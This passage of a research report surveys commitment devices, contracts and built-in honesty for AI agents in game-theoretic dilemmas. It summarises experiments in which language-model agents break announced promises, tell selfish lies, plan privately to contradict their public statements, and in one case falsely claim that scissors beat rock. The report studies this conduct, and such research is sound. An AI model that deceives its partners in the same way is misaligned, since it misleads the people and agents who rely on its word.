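Agents can also delegate their decisions to a mediator, which Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) describe as a reliable entity that offers to play on the agents' behalf, follows a plan fixed in advance, and cannot force anyone to use it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the plan can be to cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and to defect on behalf of the one that delegates if only one does.

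| | B delegates | B cooperates itself | B defects itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A cooperates itself** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects itself** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than defecting, and it is better if B delegates too (2 points instead of 1). Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant. Kalai and colleagues reach the same result with a divorcing couple who can hire either tough lawyers, who are always aggressive, or flexible ones, who cooperate only when they face another flexible lawyer. Both spouses do best to hire a flexible lawyer, and the settlement is friendly.

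Both agents defecting without delegating to the mediator is still an equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to delegate. But an agent that delegates alone also loses nothing, provided that the mediator charges no fee for a failed attempt. In the repeated game, by contrast, an agent that trusted a constant defector lost a point.

Monderer and Tennenholtz focused mostly on larger groups, where several agents might collude. They show that in many kinds of game, a mediator can produce good outcomes that no colluding group would gain by disrupting.

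### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how to do without a mediator's judgement. Each owner submits a program, and a shared computer runs both. Because programs are also text files, each can read the other. Suppose both owners submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and earn 2 points each. If B's owner submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1.

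This gives "I'll cooperate if you will" an exact meaning. But it is very fragile, because a single extra space in one of the files leads to mutual defection, and two companies that wrote their agents separately would never pass the test.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that can cooperate without being identical. The simplest one searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs both find a proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can prove S itself.

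In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that is easier to run. With a small probability ε, it cooperates regardless of what its opponent does. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another simulation and all the others copy it. If ε is 5%, the chain is about 20 programs long on average. An opponent that always defects gets 3 points in 5% of games and 1 point in the rest, for an average of 1.1, which is less than the 2 points it would earn by cooperating.

 

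Either design would be hard to use with a language model. Its owner could publish the prompt and even the weights, but a partner that read them would still not know what the model would do. Both designs also assume that the program shown to the partner is the one that acts. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs may not have the authority to carry out the moves they select.

### How much commitment can achieve

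Kalai and colleagues proved that conditional commitments are about as powerful as endless repetition. For any two-player game with a finite number of actions, they construct a set of commitment devices whose equilibria include every outcome that gives each player at least its minimax payoff. Either player can ignore the devices and play the game as it stands. The folk theorem allows the same outcomes for patient players in a repeated game, but here the players need only one round, so δ plays no role. They add that the technique extends to larger groups.

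The theorem covers outcomes that depend on a lottery, which matters when the agents want something they can't share. Suppose agents A and B both want an item. The one that gets it earns 3 points and the one that gives way earns 2, but neither earns anything if both insist or both give way. They can sign a contract under which each submits a sealed number, either 1 or 2. A gets the item if the numbers match, and B gets it if they differ. An agent that picks its number at random can expect 2.5 points whatever the other submits, so neither can rig the draw and they don't need an outsider to toss a coin.

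Tennenholtz had already proved a similar theorem for programs, but his programs randomize separately and so cannot coordinate on a lottery of this kind. In one game that Kalai and colleagues analyse, his method gives each player at most 3.125 points if both are treated equally, while theirs gives each 5.

Like the folk theorem for repeated games, this one allows many outcomes, some of them lopsided, and does not predict which the players will reach. Kalai and colleagues think that talking helps players settle on one. Two parties in an estate agent's office with a drawer full of possible contracts are unlikely to sign the same one by chance, but they probably will if they can discuss it first. As with Susan and Roberto's choice of restaurant, neither has much reason to lie about which one they will choose.

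### Promises that nobody has to accept

Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, found that binding promises of payment do not always lead to efficient outcomes when each player makes them independently, even if the players have complete information and contracts cost nothing. In their model, players make these promises before a game, and the payments depend on what everyone then does.

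*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) starts with a case that looks encouraging: this report's Prisoner's Dilemma, with 2 points subtracted from every payoff. Each player promises to pay the other 1 point for cooperating. When both cooperate, the payments cancel out and neither gains by defecting, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium.

But neither player loses by defecting either. Promises of 1.5 points would give both a reason to cooperate, but they would not last. If B has promised 1.5, A can cut its own promise to 1.01 and B will still cooperate. A then gets 2 + 1.5 − 1.01 = 2.49 points instead of 2. B has the same incentive, so the margin above 1 point disappears.

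An agent can also use promises to bind itself in a harmful way. Geffner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each would rather the other swerved. The first driver promises to pay the second 20 points if the first swerves and the second goes straight. No outcome of the original game is worth more than 2 points to either driver, so the first will certainly go straight, and the second has to swerve.

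The same trick can destroy cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a lone defector earns 3.5 points instead of 3. A promises B a ruinous sum if A cooperates, which guarantees that A will defect. A also offers B slightly more than 1 point to cooperate anyway, and B accepts because defecting would earn it only 1. A earns almost 2.5 points. A can adjust its offer to make this work whatever B has promised, and B can do the same to A. Mutual cooperation produces only 4 points in total, so at least one agent gets 2 or less from it and would rather use the trick.

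With the original payoff of 3, the trick earns slightly less than 2 points and isn't worth using. Tewolde and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that one-sided promises will not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used here, cooperation can still occur, but only through promises that leave both agents indifferent.

The remedy is to require consent. If either agent can cancel all the promises before play begins, B cancels when it sees A's trick, both defect, and A gets 1 point. Geffner and colleagues consider this power unrealistic because it lets players nullify other people's binding contracts. They propose that players make promises in small, capped steps and continue only while everyone agrees. In one example, a deal gains one player 10 points and loses the other 3. The first player promises the other 6 points, in six steps of 1 point, leaving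 them with 4 and 3. If either player departs from the plan, the other ends the process, and no single step is large enough to upset the original equilibrium. They compare this to disarmament, where countries reduce their arsenals gradually so that nobody becomes an easy target. An ordinary contract has a simpler safeguard, since it binds nobody until both sides sign.

### Contracts between learning agents

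Before researchers gave contracts to language models, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues tested them on agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward (*Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2024). The agents could voluntarily agree to binding transfers of reward under conditions specified in advance. An earlier version, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), includes this report's Prisoner's Dilemma with 3 points subtracted from every payoff, and a contract under which a player who defects alone transfers 1.5 points to the other player.

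Haupt and colleagues prove that if the agents can see the whole state of the game and have enough contracts to choose from, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats is socially optimal, meaning that it maximizes the agents' total payoff. This is stronger than the folk theorems, which permit good outcomes without excluding bad ones. The result depends on one agent proposing a contract that the others accept or refuse. For example, A could propose that both cooperate, that any defector pay heavy compensation, and that B pay A 0.9 points for the deal. B accepts because it would get 1.1 points rather than the 1 it would get by refusing, and A gets 2.9. The proposer wants the total to be as large as possible because it keeps almost all of the gain. Tewolde and colleagues name this unequal split as a drawback.

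In the earlier version, the researchers tested five games with groups of two, four and eight agents, repeating each experiment five times. The games ranged from single-move dilemmas to simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. Contracts generally helped, but not always. Learning to use them was itself difficult, because an agent has to discover both which contracts are worth signing and how to behave under each one. Haupt and colleagues developed a special training method for this.

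The researchers designed the possible contracts by hand, and the software made every payment automatically, so no agent could break a contract it had signed. The experiments are therefore good evidence that selfish learners will accept useful contracts and adapt to them. They did not test whether anyone could enforce those contracts outside a simulation.

### Enforcers, evidence and gaps in the terms

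Somebody has to hold the deposit, run the programs or collect the compensation, and that party could cheat as well. Suppose an escrow holder earns a fee of 0.1 points per deal and is holding two deposits of 1.5. If it steals them, it gains 3 points and loses its future business, so it stays honest only if it expects more than 30 further deals. Commitment devices therefore still depend on the enforcer's reputation. Their defenders can reply that this is a much easier problem. A market with thousands of short-lived agents may need only a few escrow holders, which have permanent identities, deal with everyone and do a narrow job that others can audit.

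Poor evidence is a harder problem. If an escrow holder notices only a share *m* of defections, the deposit must exceed 1/*m* points. When it notices one in ten, each agent has to put up more than 10 points to protect a deal worth 2. Larger deposits can make up for missed defections, but they also increase what an honest agent loses when it is penalized by mistake. If the escrow holder wrongly penalizes a share *f* of honest agents, the deposit must exceed 1/(*m* − *f*). With *m* at 10% and *f* at 5%, that threshold is 20 points, and an honest agent with that much on deposit can expect to lose 1 point to mistaken penalties, which is its entire gain from cooperating. In this game, a deposit is worthwhile only if the escrow holder is more than twice as likely to penalize a cheat as an honest agent.

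If the escrow holder passed forfeited deposits to the other agent, wrongful penalties would cancel out on average between honest partners, but each agent would profit from accusing the other falsely.

Defenders of commitment can answer that agents should write contracts about things that are easy to check, such as payments, delivery dates and posted prices. Private facts may also become easier to check if agents can commit to disclosing them. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proposes devices that reveal an agent's information only under certain conditions, and proves a folk theorem for them that requires no third-party mediator. With a device that could disclose only genuine invoices, Claude Opus 5.5 could have shown the rival supplier its real price of $1.35 or kept quiet, but could not have invented a price of $1.00.

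No contract covers every case, either. A deal to charge at least $2.15 for water doesn't stop an agent from giving away a snack with each bottle. Closing such gaps takes effort, and Ganglmair, Klix and Shin (2025) stress that designing and enforcing formal contracts uses resources.

An incomplete contract can still be much better than none. Haupt and colleagues prove that a richer set of possible contracts raises total welfare even when agents see only part of what is happening, so agents can benefit from each improvement without waiting for a perfect contract. Wyse and colleagues also cite economists' speculation that AI agents could dramatically reduce the cost of reaching detailed, tailored agreements.

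The agents can also leave some questions open until they arise. Wyse and colleagues compare contracts that a program executes automatically with contracts written in ordinary language. For the latter, a separate judge model reads the whole negotiation and decides whether the agreement covers a particular move. Code gives the same result every time but covers only the cases its programmers anticipated. A judge can handle unforeseen cases, but the parties then depend on its reading of what they meant, and an agent that expects this has a reason to negotiate in vague terms.

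## The case for agents that keep their word without enforcement

If agents kept their promises without enforcement, nobody would need to hold deposits or interpret vague contracts. Suppose developers train both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma to act as if they would lose 1.5 points for breaking a promise. Once both have promised to cooperate, they behave exactly like agents that have each deposited 1.5 points, and both cooperate. An escrow holder has to demand larger deposits to make up for defections it misses, but the trained penalty doesn't need to be larger because an agent always knows what it did.

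Built-in honesty could also work where contracts don't. A supplier that can't see Claude Opus 5.5's invoices can't enforce a clause against invented prices, but an agent with a strong aversion to lying wouldn't invent prices in the first place. An agent that cared about the purpose of a price agreement also wouldn't get around it by giving away a snack with each bottle of water.

### Free promises between people

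Many people keep promises that nobody can enforce. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had anonymous pairs of students play a game once. Player A first decides whether to enter a partnership with player B. If A stays out, each gets $5. If A enters, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling always gives B $10, and it gives A $12 unless the die shows a 1, in which case A gets nothing. So an A who gets nothing can't tell whether B cheated. A selfish B never rolls, so an A who expects this stays out.

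When B could first send A a written note, the share of Bs who chose to roll rose from 44% to 67%, and the share of As who entered rose from 56% to 74%. In another version, A and B each got $7 if A stayed out, which made the partnership less attractive. Notes from B still raised rolling from 25% to 49%. Notes from A to B made no significant difference.

Of the Bs who promised to roll, 79% did, compared with 33% of those who could have promised but didn't. Part of this gap may be because people who already meant to roll were more willing to promise it. Comparing sessions with and without notes gives better evidence that communication changed behavior, because participants didn't choose which kind of session they joined.

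### Guilt or a taste for keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt aversion, meaning that people dislike giving someone less than that person expected. A expects $10 on average if A is certain B will roll, and $5 if A thinks the chance is 50%. Suppose B feels 60 cents' worth of guilt for every dollar of A's disappointment. Not rolling earns B an extra $4. If B believes A puts the chance of rolling at 90%, cheating causes $5.40 of guilt, so B rolls. At 50%, it causes only $3 of guilt, so B cheats. In this theory, a promise works by raising A's expectations, which makes B feel worse about cheating.

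The other explanation is that people dislike breaking their word, regardless of what others expect. Charness and Dufwenberg argue against a fixed cost of lying, partly because poker players bluff without remorse. They also found that Bs with similar beliefs about A's expectations were about equally likely to roll whether B or A had written the note. But that comparison involved only 88 Bs, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

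Their data also show that Bs who rolled thought A expected more of them, but this could be because people who plan to roll assume that others can predict it. Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) describes an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. Pairs of students exchanged messages before learning which of them would choose between rolling and taking all the money. Vanberg then switched partners in half the pairs. The choosers knew about the switch and could read their new partner's earlier conversation, but the partners didn't know. A partner who had received a promise would therefore expect the same treatment whether or not the pair had been switched, but in the switched pairs the chooser wasn't the person who had made that promise.

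Choosers who had made a promise rolled 73% of the time when they kept the same partner, but 54% of the time when they were switched to a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. They believed that both kinds of partner had similar expectations. In the switched pairs, whether the new partner had received a promise made no significant difference. This is strong evidence that people care about keeping their own word, though expectations may matter too. The preference is limited, since 27% of the choosers who kept their partner broke their promise.

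The distinction matters for designing agents. An agent with only guilt aversion would lie freely in a market where nobody believed it, because its lies would disappoint no one. An agent that valued keeping its word would do so even with a partner that expected it to cheat.

### Asking a model to be cooperative

The easiest way to give a language model such a preference is to describe a character in its prompt. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) prompted three versions of GPT-3.5 to act as characters ranging from a "selfless philanthropist" to a "ruthless equities trader". The models played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a one-shot game in which they divided money with a passive partner. Altruistic and cooperative characters gave and cooperated most, selfish and competitive ones least, and a neutral control fell in between. The altruistic and cooperative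 characters also responded to their opponents' behavior. However, the data convincingly supported only three of the ten hypotheses, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

An agent's owner can remove a character set by a prompt at any time, and can just as easily ask for a ruthless trader. Without such a prompt, whether the agent cooperates depends on the model. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma framed as a business story in which the profitable action is unethical. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o remained relatively cooperative, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated little whatever the opponent did.

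### Training for moral play

Developers can instead build the preference into the model's weights. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with rewards that reflected moral principles as well as the game's own payoffs. The model learned not to defect against a partner that had cooperated, and what it learned carried over to four other simple games. Moral rewards could also undo earlier training in selfish play. But a version trained to raise the players' total payoff kept cooperating even where this did harm.

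*MoralReason* (2025) objects that these test games were too similar to the training game to show that the model had learned a general principle. Later work gives this objection some support, because it found that transfer depended on the training games. *Pedagogical Games* fine-tuned a model only on games written in numbers, without any moral language, and found that it took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. This happened only after training on repeated public goods games, in which each member of a group can pay into a common fund that benefits everyone, and not after training on reciprocity between pairs. The games also had to be about as complex as the model could handle.

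Training on payoffs alone has the opposite effect. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves, rewarding each player only for its own score. All of them ended up greedy. In one game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round, and each has a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points and the other at 1, so the pair earns most if they tell each other the truth and the winner takes everything. After talking, they claim coins at the same time, and if they claim more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their claims. The greedy agents told the truth about their hands and then both claimed all ten coins.

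Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment, which trains an agent to reciprocate. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its advantage, meaning how much better the agent scored than it would usually expect. Advantage Alignment strengthens the action according to

own advantage + β × (own past advantages) × (partner's advantage),

where recent rounds count most in the past advantages and β sets the strength of the effect. If the agent has been doing well, the extra term rewards actions that help its partner. If it has been doing badly, for instance because the partner is cheating it, the same term rewards actions that hurt the partner.

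They compared these agents with greedy agents and with agents trained to maximize the pair's total score. All were versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the average points per round in Trust-and-Split:

| Agent | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | Greedy opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained for the total score | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

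The agents trained for the total score cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but a greedy agent could easily exploit them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from cooperation and were nearly safe from exploitation. However, two of the method's eight training runs still produced greedy agents, so it was less reliable than its average results would imply. On another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model produced malformed output.

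These agents also don't quite meet the third view's standard. They punish a greedy partner in later rounds and forgive it when it improves, much like tit-for-tat. This is learned direct reciprocity, which gives little reason to expect the same agents to keep a promise to someone they will never meet again.

### Is it best to keep every promise?

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested promises between people and AI agents that would not meet again. In the experiment, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the other player got 10. Before choosing, each player sent two free-form messages. Some students played other students, and the rest played GPT-4 agents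 with one of three characters. The cooperative character cared about both players' payoffs, and the selfish one cared only about its own. The fair one cared about fairness but put its own interests somewhat ahead of its partner's.

Only the fair agents got as much cooperation from people as other people did. They reached more agreements to cooperate than human pairs did, but sometimes broke them. The cooperative agents always kept their promises, yet people cooperated with them significantly less, by about half a standard deviation. People cooperated least with the selfish agents, which often broke their promises. These results held whether the researchers told students they were playing machines or only that they might be.

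Students rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy than humans, but broke promises to them more often than to the fair agents. Most likely, some students exploited the cooperative agents. Each student met the same type of agent in every round and saw the result each time, so a student facing cooperative agents could work out that defecting was safe.

Wang and colleagues also found that people cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises, but this doesn't show that breaking promises helps. The comparison combines agents with three different characters, which also wrote different things. Human raters judged that the fair agents broke agreements mostly because they feared being cheated or ending up with less than their partner. An honest agent can protect itself by promising less. It could say "I'll cooperate unless I think you're going to defect", and then defect without breaking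 its word.

### Who would choose an honest agent?

Tewolde and colleagues object that prompting and fine-tuning work only if users or developers choose to make their agents ethical. They also expect optimization to favour defection in one-shot dilemmas. All six models they tested defected in such games when no mechanism supported cooperation.

This pressure is strong in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If partners can't tell honest agents from cheats that make the same promise, a cheat earns 1 point more than an honest agent, however many honest agents there are. Owners who copy the agents that earn most will therefore switch to cheats. The simple fine-tuning method in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) would make the switch easy, since it can train GPT-4o to be either purely selfish or moral.

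Supporters of built-in honesty can reply that enforcement takes work too, since somebody has to build an escrow service and persuade agents to use it. But one good escrow service can protect everyone who signs up, whereas a developer who builds honest agents can't make other developers' agents honest.

A better reply is that partners may seek out agents known to be honest. If honest agents meet an honest partner with probability *h* and cheats do so with probability *d*, honest agents earn 2*h* points on average and cheats earn 1 + 2*d*. Honest agents therefore do better when *h* − *d* is above 1/2. If the probabilities are 90% and 30%, honest agents earn 1.8 points and cheats earn 1.6. If they are 70% and 30%, honest agents earn 1.4 and cheats earn 1.6. An honest agent that recognizes a cheat can also refuse to promise anything and defect openly, which earns it 1 point instead of 0.

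Even selfish training can produce cooperative agents if their partners reciprocate. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent purely for its own score against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate. Against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the same kind of training produced an agent that sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim. But the game was repeated, so mistreating a partner could lower the learner's score in later rounds.

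In a one-shot deal, a partner has to judge beforehand whether an agent is honest. Language models have an advantage over people here because millions of agents may run on the same model, which anyone can test before dealing with them. A developer that sells to many owners over many years also has a reputation to protect, even if each agent exists for only one purchase. However, an owner can privately instruct an agent to cheat, and testing the model alone won't reveal that. The partner would need someone to certify both the model and its instructions, and would have to trust that certifier much as it would trust an escrow holder.

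## How often language models break promises that nothing enforces

Escrow services and reputation systems take effort to build, and agents would have little use for them if they kept their promises anyway. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues told each of nine models what it had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash, and hardly differed between groups of three, four and five players.

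The models faced six games, each played once:

| Game | What a player chooses | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | A cheap or an expensive dish | The diners split the bill equally, so each pays only part of the cost of its own dish |
| Public Goods | 0 to 5 tokens to pay into a pool | The pool grows by half and all players share it equally, whatever they paid in |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 0 to 5 fish to catch | If the total exceeds three fish per player, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing |
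| Weakest Link | An effort from 0 to 5 | The reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, and effort is costly |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | To volunteer or not | A volunteer gets 0 and the others get 1, but if nobody volunteers, all lose 5 |
| El Farol Bar | To go to a bar or stay home | Going earns 10 if fewer than half the players go and loses 5 otherwise; staying earns 0 |

### What the 56.6% consists of

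The average is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it looks. The researchers paired every announcement a player could make with every situation the others' announcements could create, so a player that ignored its own announcement would still match it by chance half the time in the games with two choices and one time in six in the games with six. Across the six games, it would break its announcement 66.7% of the time on average. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7%, and GPT-5's rates in the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods were 50% and 83%, the same as such a player's. Most of the other models took some account of their announcements. Qwen3-30B, one of the smallest, kept every announcement in Public Goods.

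Many of the broken promises also harmed nobody. Suppose three fishermen share the lake, and it collapses if they catch more than 9 fish in total. The model has announced 2 fish and each of the others has announced 4. If all three keep their word, they catch 10 and get nothing. If the model catches 1 fish instead, the lake survives and everyone is better off. Shi and colleagues count this as a lie but call it "win-win", because the liar gains and the group loses nothing. They call a lie selfish if the liar gains at the group's expense, altruistic if the group gains and the liar doesn't, and sabotaging if neither gains.

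In the five-player games, the nine models told win-win lies in about 30% of scenarios, selfish lies in 16%, sabotaging lies in 9% and altruistic lies in 3%, averaging their published rates. Selfish lies, the kind that contracts and reputation are meant to prevent, therefore made up fewer than a third of the broken announcements. The models held back somewhat from selfish lies, telling one in 38% of the scenarios that allowed it, compared with 73% for win-win lies. But in the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, where the only profitable lies are selfish, GPT-5 told one every time it could gain by doing so.

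Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the brief reasoning given for each of the 20,428 broken announcements. Half of these explanations never mentioned the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging the change. About 30% described the change in neutral terms such as "reconsidering". Only 16% mentioned lying, breaking a promise, or how the announcement might influence others' actions. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that models pursue points without reflection, not that they deliberately deceive.

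That conclusion fits some models much better than others. GPT-5-mini left out the announcement in 83% of its explanations, compared with 19% for Qwen3-235B. The prompt also asked for brief reasoning, and an announcement can affect a model's choice without appearing in its explanation. Some of the records also look unreliable. In one published example, Qwen3-30B's explanation supports catching the 0 fish it had announced, but its recorded catch is 5.

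### Is it a lie if someone else wrote the promise?

The researchers assigned the announcements, so breaking one is not clearly a lie. The model also only read a sentence saying what other agents had announced, so there were no actual agents to mislead.

If models resemble people, tests that use assigned announcements may well overstate how readily a model breaks its own word. People in Vanberg's experiment were less likely to honour somebody else's promise than their own, and an assigned announcement is more like somebody else's promise. Shi and colleagues argue that a model which breaks assigned announcements would probably break its own as well, but the comparison with people makes that doubtful.

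The experiment shows that a public announcement constrains several of these models little or not at all when their instructions mention only points. An owner who tells a purchasing agent to get the best deal, without mentioning honesty, gives it a fairly similar instruction.

### Announcements the models wrote themselves

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the models write announcements in their own words. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and say. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and chose their actions. Afterwards they learned what everyone had announced, done and earned. Each agent gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 with a short comment, and reread these notes before writing its next plan.

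When all five agents ran on the same model, they broke their announcements at these rates, averaged over 20 games of ten rounds:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Public Goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
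| El Farol Bar | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |

So writing their own announcements did not make the models honest. No model was consistently honest or dishonest across games. Llama kept nine in ten of its announcements about fish but almost none about going to the bar. In the Weakest Link game, every Claude agent kept its promise of full effort. Agents have a reason to keep that promise, because if the others make full effort, an agent that does less earns less. GPT-5.2 had the same reason but averaged only 0.62 points a round, compared with Claude's 5.

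In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents announced that they would volunteer. No agent volunteered in any of the 20 games with each model, so every agent lost 5 points.

In about 79% of the broken announcements across all the groups in the table, the agent's private plan already contradicted what it announced. In the Diner's Dilemma, the figure was over 96% for both GPT-5.2 and Llama. But when GPT-5.2 broke its word in the Volunteer's Dilemma, it had planned to do so only 4.5% of the time. In that game, an agent's best choice depends on whether others offer to volunteer, so an agent can announce its plan honestly and then change its mind after hearing theirs. Calling that deception seems harsh, although the others are still let down.

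The prompts probably explain much of the apparent contradiction between these plans and the one-shot experiment, in which models mostly didn't mention that they were breaking their word. The planning prompt asked each agent what it would do and, separately, what it would say in public, which invites it to consider making the two differ. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect what produced the action.

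### Ten rounds of practice

The averages in the table don't show whether a group's behavior changed over time. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round of the Diner's Dilemma, as did Llama in the El Farol Bar game. Other groups quickly became more honest. The Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma, for example, broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second. Llama's rate in the Weakest Link game fell more slowly, from 72% to 10% over the ten rounds. Only GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma clearly got worse, going from 10% in the first round to 38% in the sixth. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to leave the volunteering to others.

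The first-round figures need careful interpretation because the published prompts never told the agents that more rounds would follow. An agent that lied in round one had no reason to think it was risking a relationship. Later, it could infer from its notes that the game was repeating, but it still didn't know how long the game would last.

Agents that became more honest did not necessarily become more cooperative. In Public Goods, each player earns 5 points if nobody contributes and 7.5 if everyone contributes everything. The GPT-5.2 and Claude groups both broke nearly all their announcements in round one and fewer than one in ten by round ten. By then the Claude agents were earning 6.07 points each, which corresponds to contributing about two of their five tokens. The GPT agents were earning 5.03, having mostly learned to announce truthfully that they would contribute almost nothing.

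The Diner's Dilemma separates honesty from cooperation even more clearly. Five diners split a bill equally. The expensive dish is worth $10 to each diner and costs $8, while the cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner gains 5 − 2 = $3 if all five order the cheap dish, and 10 − 8 = $2 if all five order the expensive one. But whatever the others order, a diner that switches from cheap to expensive gets $5 more enjoyment and pays only 6 / 5 = $1.20 more, so it is $3.80 better off.

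Llama's agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in this game, for unclear reasons, by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They still earned $2.99 a round, almost the most a group can get. They gave each other an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5, even though nearly all of them cooperated nearly all the time. GPT-5.2's agents lied about as often, but they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and they earned exactly $2.00 a round.

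When GPT-5.2 and Claude agents played together, they all ordered the expensive dish in every round and earned $2.00. Shi and colleagues report that about 90% of the agents falsely announced the cheap dish in the first round, but that by the fourth round both models were truthfully announcing the expensive one and their trust in each other had risen to around 4. The switch to honesty was less complete when four GPT agents played with one Claude agent that announced first. The GPT agents broke 66% of their announcements over the whole game, and cooperation was again zero.

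### One Llama among four Claudes

Agents from different companies will often have to deal with each other, and results were much more unequal when they did. When one Llama agent joined four Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma and announced first, it earned $0.02 a round on average, while each Claude agent earned $2.62. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned $0.82 and they earned $2.37. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Llama earned less when it announced last, after seeing everyone else's announcement. It then earned $0.23 a round among GPT agents and lost $0.10 a round among Claude agents.

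Shi and colleagues attribute this to how the models treat announcements. In their account, Llama takes them as commitments and orders the cheap option when the others say they will, whereas Claude and GPT treat them as cheap talk and order the expensive option regardless.

Their figures for the Claude groups point to a simpler explanation. Given the prices above, average earnings of $0.02 and $2.62 are possible only if the Claude agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 52% of rounds. The Claude agents broke only 14% of their announcements, so they must usually have announced that they would order the expensive dish. Llama therefore lost money mostly to agents that were telling it the truth. It had also ordered the cheap dish in all-Llama groups, where every agent announced the expensive one, so its cheap orders can't depend on others promising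 to order cheap. The GPT agents lied far more often, in 79% of their announcements, but gained less at Llama's expense.

Llama's trust scores fit this reading. Its average trust in the Claude agents rose from 2.1 in the early rounds to 3.3 in the late ones, while it was earning almost nothing. The scores seem to have tracked whether the other agents' actions matched their words, which they increasingly did. A reputation system that recorded only broken promises would also have missed Llama's low earnings, and would have given these Claude agents a fairly good record. An enforced agreement about what to order would have protected Llama.

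The gap was about as large in the reverse pairing, where a single Claude agent announcing first among four Llamas earned $5.99 a round and the Llamas earned $1.95. Two Llamas among three GPT-5.2 agents earned $4.38 each and the GPT agents $1.53, which is possible only if the GPT agents ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time. They never did so among themselves, and the published results don't explain the change. In Public Goods, the gaps were much smaller, at no more than 0.45 points. An agent's losses to another model in one game are therefore a poor predictor of its losses in another.

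### Settings where models mostly keep their word

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, in which groups of five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could write messages before deciding how many to contribute. As in Shi's experiments, the prompt told agents to maximise their own earnings. Qwen Plus broke 13.3% of its explicit promises, such as a promise to contribute 15 tokens. The other five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3) broke far fewer.

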